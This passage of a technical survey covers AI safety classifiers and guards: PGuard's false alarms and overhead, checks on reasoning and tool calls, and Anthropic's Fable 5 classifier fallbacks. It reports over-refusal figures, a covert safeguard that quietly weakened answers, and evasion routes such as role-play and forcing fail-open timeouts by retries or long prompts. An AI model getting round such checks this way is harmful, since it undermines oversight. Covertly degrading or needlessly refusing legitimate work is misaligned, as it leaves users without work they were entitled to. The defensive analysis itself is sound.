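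PGuard's clearest weakness is false alarms. It flagged about nine times as many of the harmless answers as Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its versions also flagged 4.4 to 5.4 per cent of answers in ordinary conversations from WildChat, compared with 1.9 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream, though a few of the flagged answers may really be harmful. An operator could send flagged cases to a second guard, as in the cascades described earlier. A second check by YuFeng-XGuard reduced the share of answers blocked from 0.215 to 0.056 per cent on Alpaca, a collection of mostly everyday requests.

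PGuard flagged 86.3 per cent of the harmful answers it detected within the first 10 per cent of the text, and 92.3 per cent within the first 20 per cent. It scored every token in this analysis, so scoring every tenth token would delay some flags slightly. The figures exclude harmful answers that PGuard missed, and they don't show whether the text was already harmful when PGuard flagged it. Many test answers are harmful from the first sentence. The recurrent version also starts from a summary of the prompt, so some early flags may be based on the question rather than the answer.

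The versions with memory give steadier scores. Among the S-Eval samples that the averaging version flagged, about 93 per cent had a run of at least 50 tokens with risk scores above 0.5, compared with 60 to 69 per cent for the stateless version. An operator could therefore require several high scores in a row without losing many detections.

All of these tests used fixed collections. The PGuard team has not tested it against people who adapt their attacks to it, and says elaborate role-play might get past it.

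### Why the overhead figures differ

On Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, PGuard reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 0.82 to 2.26 per cent, depending on the version and the length of the prompt. ADTGuard, also a probe, added 12 per cent to the time per request. The tests differ in almost every respect:

| Probe | Protected model | Requests at once | Scores during the answer | What the team measured | Overhead |
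|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADTGuard | Qwen3-8B Base | 1 | Every token | Time per request | 12.4% |
| PGuard | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | Every p-th token | Tokens per second | 1.1–1.9% |
| PGuard | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 8 | Every p-th token | Tokens per second | 0.8–2.3% |
| SingProbe | Ling-3.0-flash | 1 to 32 | Every token | Time between tokens | 0.2–0.5% |

A probe's relative overhead is usually lower on a larger model, because the same added time is a smaller share of a longer step. ADTGuard's 2.33 milliseconds per token are 12 per cent of a 19-millisecond step but would be only 4 per cent of a 60-millisecond one. But model size can't explain much of the gap between ADTGuard and PGuard, because PGuard's overhead was just as low on a model with 9 billion weights, and the 122-billion model uses only about 10 billion of its weights for any one token.

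A probe can add less time per request when the engine handles more requests at once, because the processor can issue the probe's operations once for the whole batch. Lenin and colleagues measured this effect with HaloGuard, their separate guard. Checking the next token took 22.2 milliseconds for one answer and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 answers together, because most of the time went into starting the GPU operations. In a test with a single request, like ADTGuard's, all of that startup time counts toward one request.

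Scoring once every p tokens can reduce the average scoring time per token by up to a factor of p. With p = 10, a classifier that takes 1 millisecond adds an average of 0.1 milliseconds per token. The memory update still runs at every token, so its time isn't reduced.

Software probably accounts for much of the rest. Wei and colleagues ran ADTGuard without CUDA graphs and copied each verdict to the main processor before continuing, so their test had none of the optimisations that PGuard depends on. *SingProbe Technical Report* shows that a probe can be fast even when the engine handles one request and the probe scores every token. Ant Group built SingProbe into both SGLang and vLLM and released versions for 29 open models. The probe added 0.18 per cent to the time between tokens with one request and 0.45 per cent with 32. When it also scored the prompt, the wait for the first token grew by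 about 1 to 2 per cent.

The PGuard paper gives a loss of 0.92 per cent in one table and 1.65 per cent in another for the same setup, the recurrent version on the 122-billion-parameter model with 4,096-token prompts. Differences between PGuard's versions that are smaller than this gap therefore mean little.

The test with eight requests also doesn't show how losing cache space would affect a full server. For the averaging and recurrent versions, the team reserved 80 per cent of GPU memory for the weights and the KV cache, instead of the 90 per cent it used with the stateless version. It gave the unprotected model the same 80 per cent, so both sides of the comparison had less cache space. Eight requests may not need that space, but a full server might have to run smaller batches without it.

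With the graphics card at its limit, the recurrent version on Qwen3.5-9B added 3.6 per cent overhead, more than twice what it added with eight requests. In the same test, the model and a large separate guard together used up to 2.7 times the resources of the unprotected model.

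## Reasoning, tool calls and what follows a flag, 2025 to 2026

Checks on a streamed answer have to be fast because somebody is waiting to read it. A check can take longer over the long passages of working that reasoning models write before they answer, which services often hide or summarise, and over the requests agents write that only another program reads.

### Hidden reasoning

If a model generates 50 tokens a second and writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 400-token answer, the reader waits a minute for the first word of the answer. A guard that takes half a second to read all the finished reasoning adds less than 1 per cent to that wait. If the guard runs alongside the model and raises a flag after 500 tokens, the host can stop the model there and save the computation for the remaining 2,900.

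The reasoning may also contain evidence that the prompt lacks, such as a plan for a harmful answer that the model has not begun to write.

However, checking the extra text causes more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags one token in 100,000, with each error independent of the others, it stops 0.4 per cent of harmless answers when it checks only the 400 visible tokens and 3.3 per cent when it checks the reasoning as well. Reasoning is also harder to judge. A model may describe how someone could misuse a chemical before refusing to help, and a guard that stops it at the description blocks a safe refusal.

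Earlier results from Yu and colleagues and from the Qwen team showed that existing guards handle such text poorly. When a guard flags the reasoning, an operator might therefore do better to check the answer more closely than to treat the flag as a verdict.

Providers publish more about keeping reasoning away from readers than about classifying it. OpenAI did not train the reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models to the same safety standard as their answers. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it tells developers not to show users the raw reasoning, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. OpenAI's list of what its GPT-5 biology monitor checks doesn't include the reasoning, so harmful reasoning would apparently matter only if it led to a harmful tool call or answer.

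Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 uses a cascade like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the second stage judges the input and output. That description doesn't specify whether "output" includes the reasoning. A flag can arrive after the reasoning has begun, since Anthropic gives developers rules for handling reasoning written before a classifier stopped the model.

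Anthropic also blocks requests for the model to put its reasoning in the visible answer. It treats these requests as distillation, the use of one model's output to train a competing one. Developers can trigger this check by accident, for example with a prompt that asks for a scratchpad section or a JSON field called "reasoning". Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt and, if they need to see how the model reached its answer, to request a summary of the reasoning through a separate setting.

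### A tool call as a release boundary

An agent acts by writing a request, which another program then carries out. The format that OpenAI (2025) published for gpt-oss, called harmony, shows where a check fits in. It uses seven special tokens from the model's vocabulary of 201,088:

| Token | Number | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| start | 200006 | The beginning of a message, followed by the role of its author |
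| channel | 200005 | The name of the channel |
| constrain | 200003 | The data format of a tool call |
| message | 200008 | The end of the header and the beginning of the content |
| end | 200007 | The end of a message |
| call | 200012 | A finished tool request; a stop token |
| return | 200002 | A finished answer; a stop token |

The model sorts its messages into three channels. "Analysis" holds the reasoning, "final" holds the answer for the user, and "commentary" holds most tool calls. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the developer has supplied a function called get_current_weather:

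1. The model writes the channel token, the word "analysis" and the message token. It then reasons, in a single sentence, that it needs the weather function, and closes the message with the end token.
2. It opens a second message with the start token and the word "assistant". After the channel token come "commentary" and the recipient, functions.get_current_weather. The constrain token and the word "json" give the data format.
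3. After the message token, it writes the input, a JSON object that sets the location to San Francisco.
4. It writes the call token. Because this is a stop token, the software stops generating.
5. The surrounding program reads the recipient and the input, and runs the function.
6. The program adds a message with the result, sunny and 20 degrees, and runs the model again on the longer text. That text still includes the reasoning from step 1.

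Nothing happens outside the model until step 5, so the release boundary lies between steps 4 and 5. A check there can examine the complete request and everything that led up to it, before a reader has seen any part of the request. If the check blocks the call, the program can return a notice of the block instead of the weather, and the model can continue from there.

If a safety check takes two seconds and runs on every tool call, an agent that makes 50 calls takes 100 seconds longer to finish its task. An operator could reserve slow checks for tools that send, delete or pay for something, but even a lookup releases information. A weather query, for example, sends a location to the weather service.

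A message's channel is a poor guide to whether it needs checking. Users do not see the analysis channel, but gpt-oss normally uses it to call its two built-in tools, which browse the web and run Python code. A safety check that skips this channel would usually miss those calls. The commentary channel sometimes contains a plan meant for the user. A program can identify tool calls more reliably by the recipient and the call token.

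OpenAI tells developers to keep a model's reasoning in the conversation while the model is working with tools, but generally to drop it from later prompts once the model has given a final answer. Someone who reviews the stored conversation afterwards won't find the reasoning unless the host logged it separately.

A classifier can also interrupt a tool call while the model is writing it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that this leaves JSON that can't be parsed, and tell developers to leave it out when they continue the conversation. Under Anthropic's current rules, if a second model takes over, the application must drop every call to its own tools that the first model wrote before the switch, including complete ones. An application that runs each call as soon as it is complete may already have run one, and dropping the call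 doesn't undo its effects.

### How an API reports a stopped answer

When a classifier stops a Claude model, the customer's program receives the "refusal" label in a response with HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. Monitoring software that counts only errors will miss these refusals. Inspect, a testing program from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports the same event under a different name, "content_filter".

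In a stream, the reason for stopping arrives at the end, after any partial text. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the response is empty and the application has to supply its own message. Resending the same request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, because the offending text is still in the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn containing that text, clear the history, or use another model.

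Anthropic's replacements for its Fable models depend on the kind of request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the latest version, Fable 5.2, lists them:

| Category | Replacement in the Claude apps | Charge if the model has written nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
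| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

Anthropic introduced the charges to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and applies them in the categories where it measures few false alarms. This implies that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity.

The apps switch models automatically and show a notice, unless the user turns switching off. API customers have to request it. If the response is streamed, the replacement model then continues from the partial text, which the application would otherwise have to discard, but it has no access to the first model's reasoning. If the response isn't streamed, the API removes the partial text and the replacement model answers from the beginning.

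Continuing the stream avoids an awkward deletion, but everything the stronger model wrote before the flag stays on the screen. How safe this is depends on how early the classifier reacts.

A single flag can affect later answers too. In the apps, the replacement model handles the conversation until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again. The API sends later turns straight to the replacement for about an hour, which avoids paying for a refusal each time. After a false alarm, a customer may therefore get a weaker model for a whole conversation about something harmless.

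### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in its announcement that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions, and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

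That figure counts sessions, so it is not comparable with the 0.05 per cent of exchanges that Anthropic's production system had refused in its shadow test. If each session had 20 exchanges, flagging 0.25 per cent of exchanges would be enough to flag about 5 per cent of sessions. The figure also combines correct flags with false alarms, and the classifiers covered much more than weapons, since Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch.

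Outside testers ran into the safeguards much more often, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article:

| Test | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These tests contain more science than ordinary traffic, so they measure the effect on scientists better than the effect on typical users. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures, which dropped its rank from second to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered its score by only 0.22 points.

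The strongest objections concerned a safeguard that users couldn't see. For some requests about developing frontier language models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic limited its effectiveness without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Steering token scores has the same drawback, because users can't see that it is happening.

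Anthropic soon reversed the decision. In a statement quoted by the developer Simon Willison, it called invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. In the same statement, which thezvi also reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that the change would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

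Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had tested the bypass on weaker models, and all of them could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. The classifier therefore added little direct protection despite the extra false alarms, though it may have made it harder to find a similar but more dangerous bypass.

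Anthropic sets the threshold so that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak then gets only those requests past the classifier. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and the margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology-related switches in Anthropic's tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms should now rarely trigger a switch, but questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still do.

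Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 confirms that its classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. None of these percentages gives the share of flags that are wrong, which a customer would need to judge the classifiers' precision.

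### When the check itself fails

A check can also time out or crash without giving a verdict. It fails open if the software then lets the request through, and fails closed if the software blocks it. The Azure OpenAI filter fails open, according to Microsoft's 2024 documentation.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and its check times out on 0.1 per cent of them. If the check fails open, 1,000 requests a day go unchecked. If it fails closed, the service refuses those 1,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless. When harmful requests are as rare as the self-harm prompts in OpenAI's sample, at 0.04 per cent, fewer than one of the 1,000 is likely to be harmful, and failing open looks reasonable.

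Failing open looks much worse when someone is attacking the service. An attacker who sends a forbidden request 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance that the check times out at least once, if the timeouts are independent. The attacker may also be able to cause timeouts, for example with extremely long prompts. Failing closed is the safer choice for dangers such as biological weapons, where one success could matter a great deal.

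Anthropic's fallback fails closed when a classifier flags a request and the replacement model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. The customer gets the refusal, along with the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic therefore advises customers to reserve enough capacity on the replacement model. This failure is easier to handle than a missing verdict because the classifier has already judged the request.

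An operator whose check has failed could also send the request to a weaker model, which can do less damage with it. Anthropic's API switches to its fallback model only when a classifier's decision triggers it. If the requested model is overloaded or has a server error, the customer gets the error.

Failing closed pauses streamed text or cuts the answer off. It often only delays a tool call, because the request is complete and the program has not yet acted on it. For example, the program can hold a payment, resend the request to the check, and pay once the check approves it.
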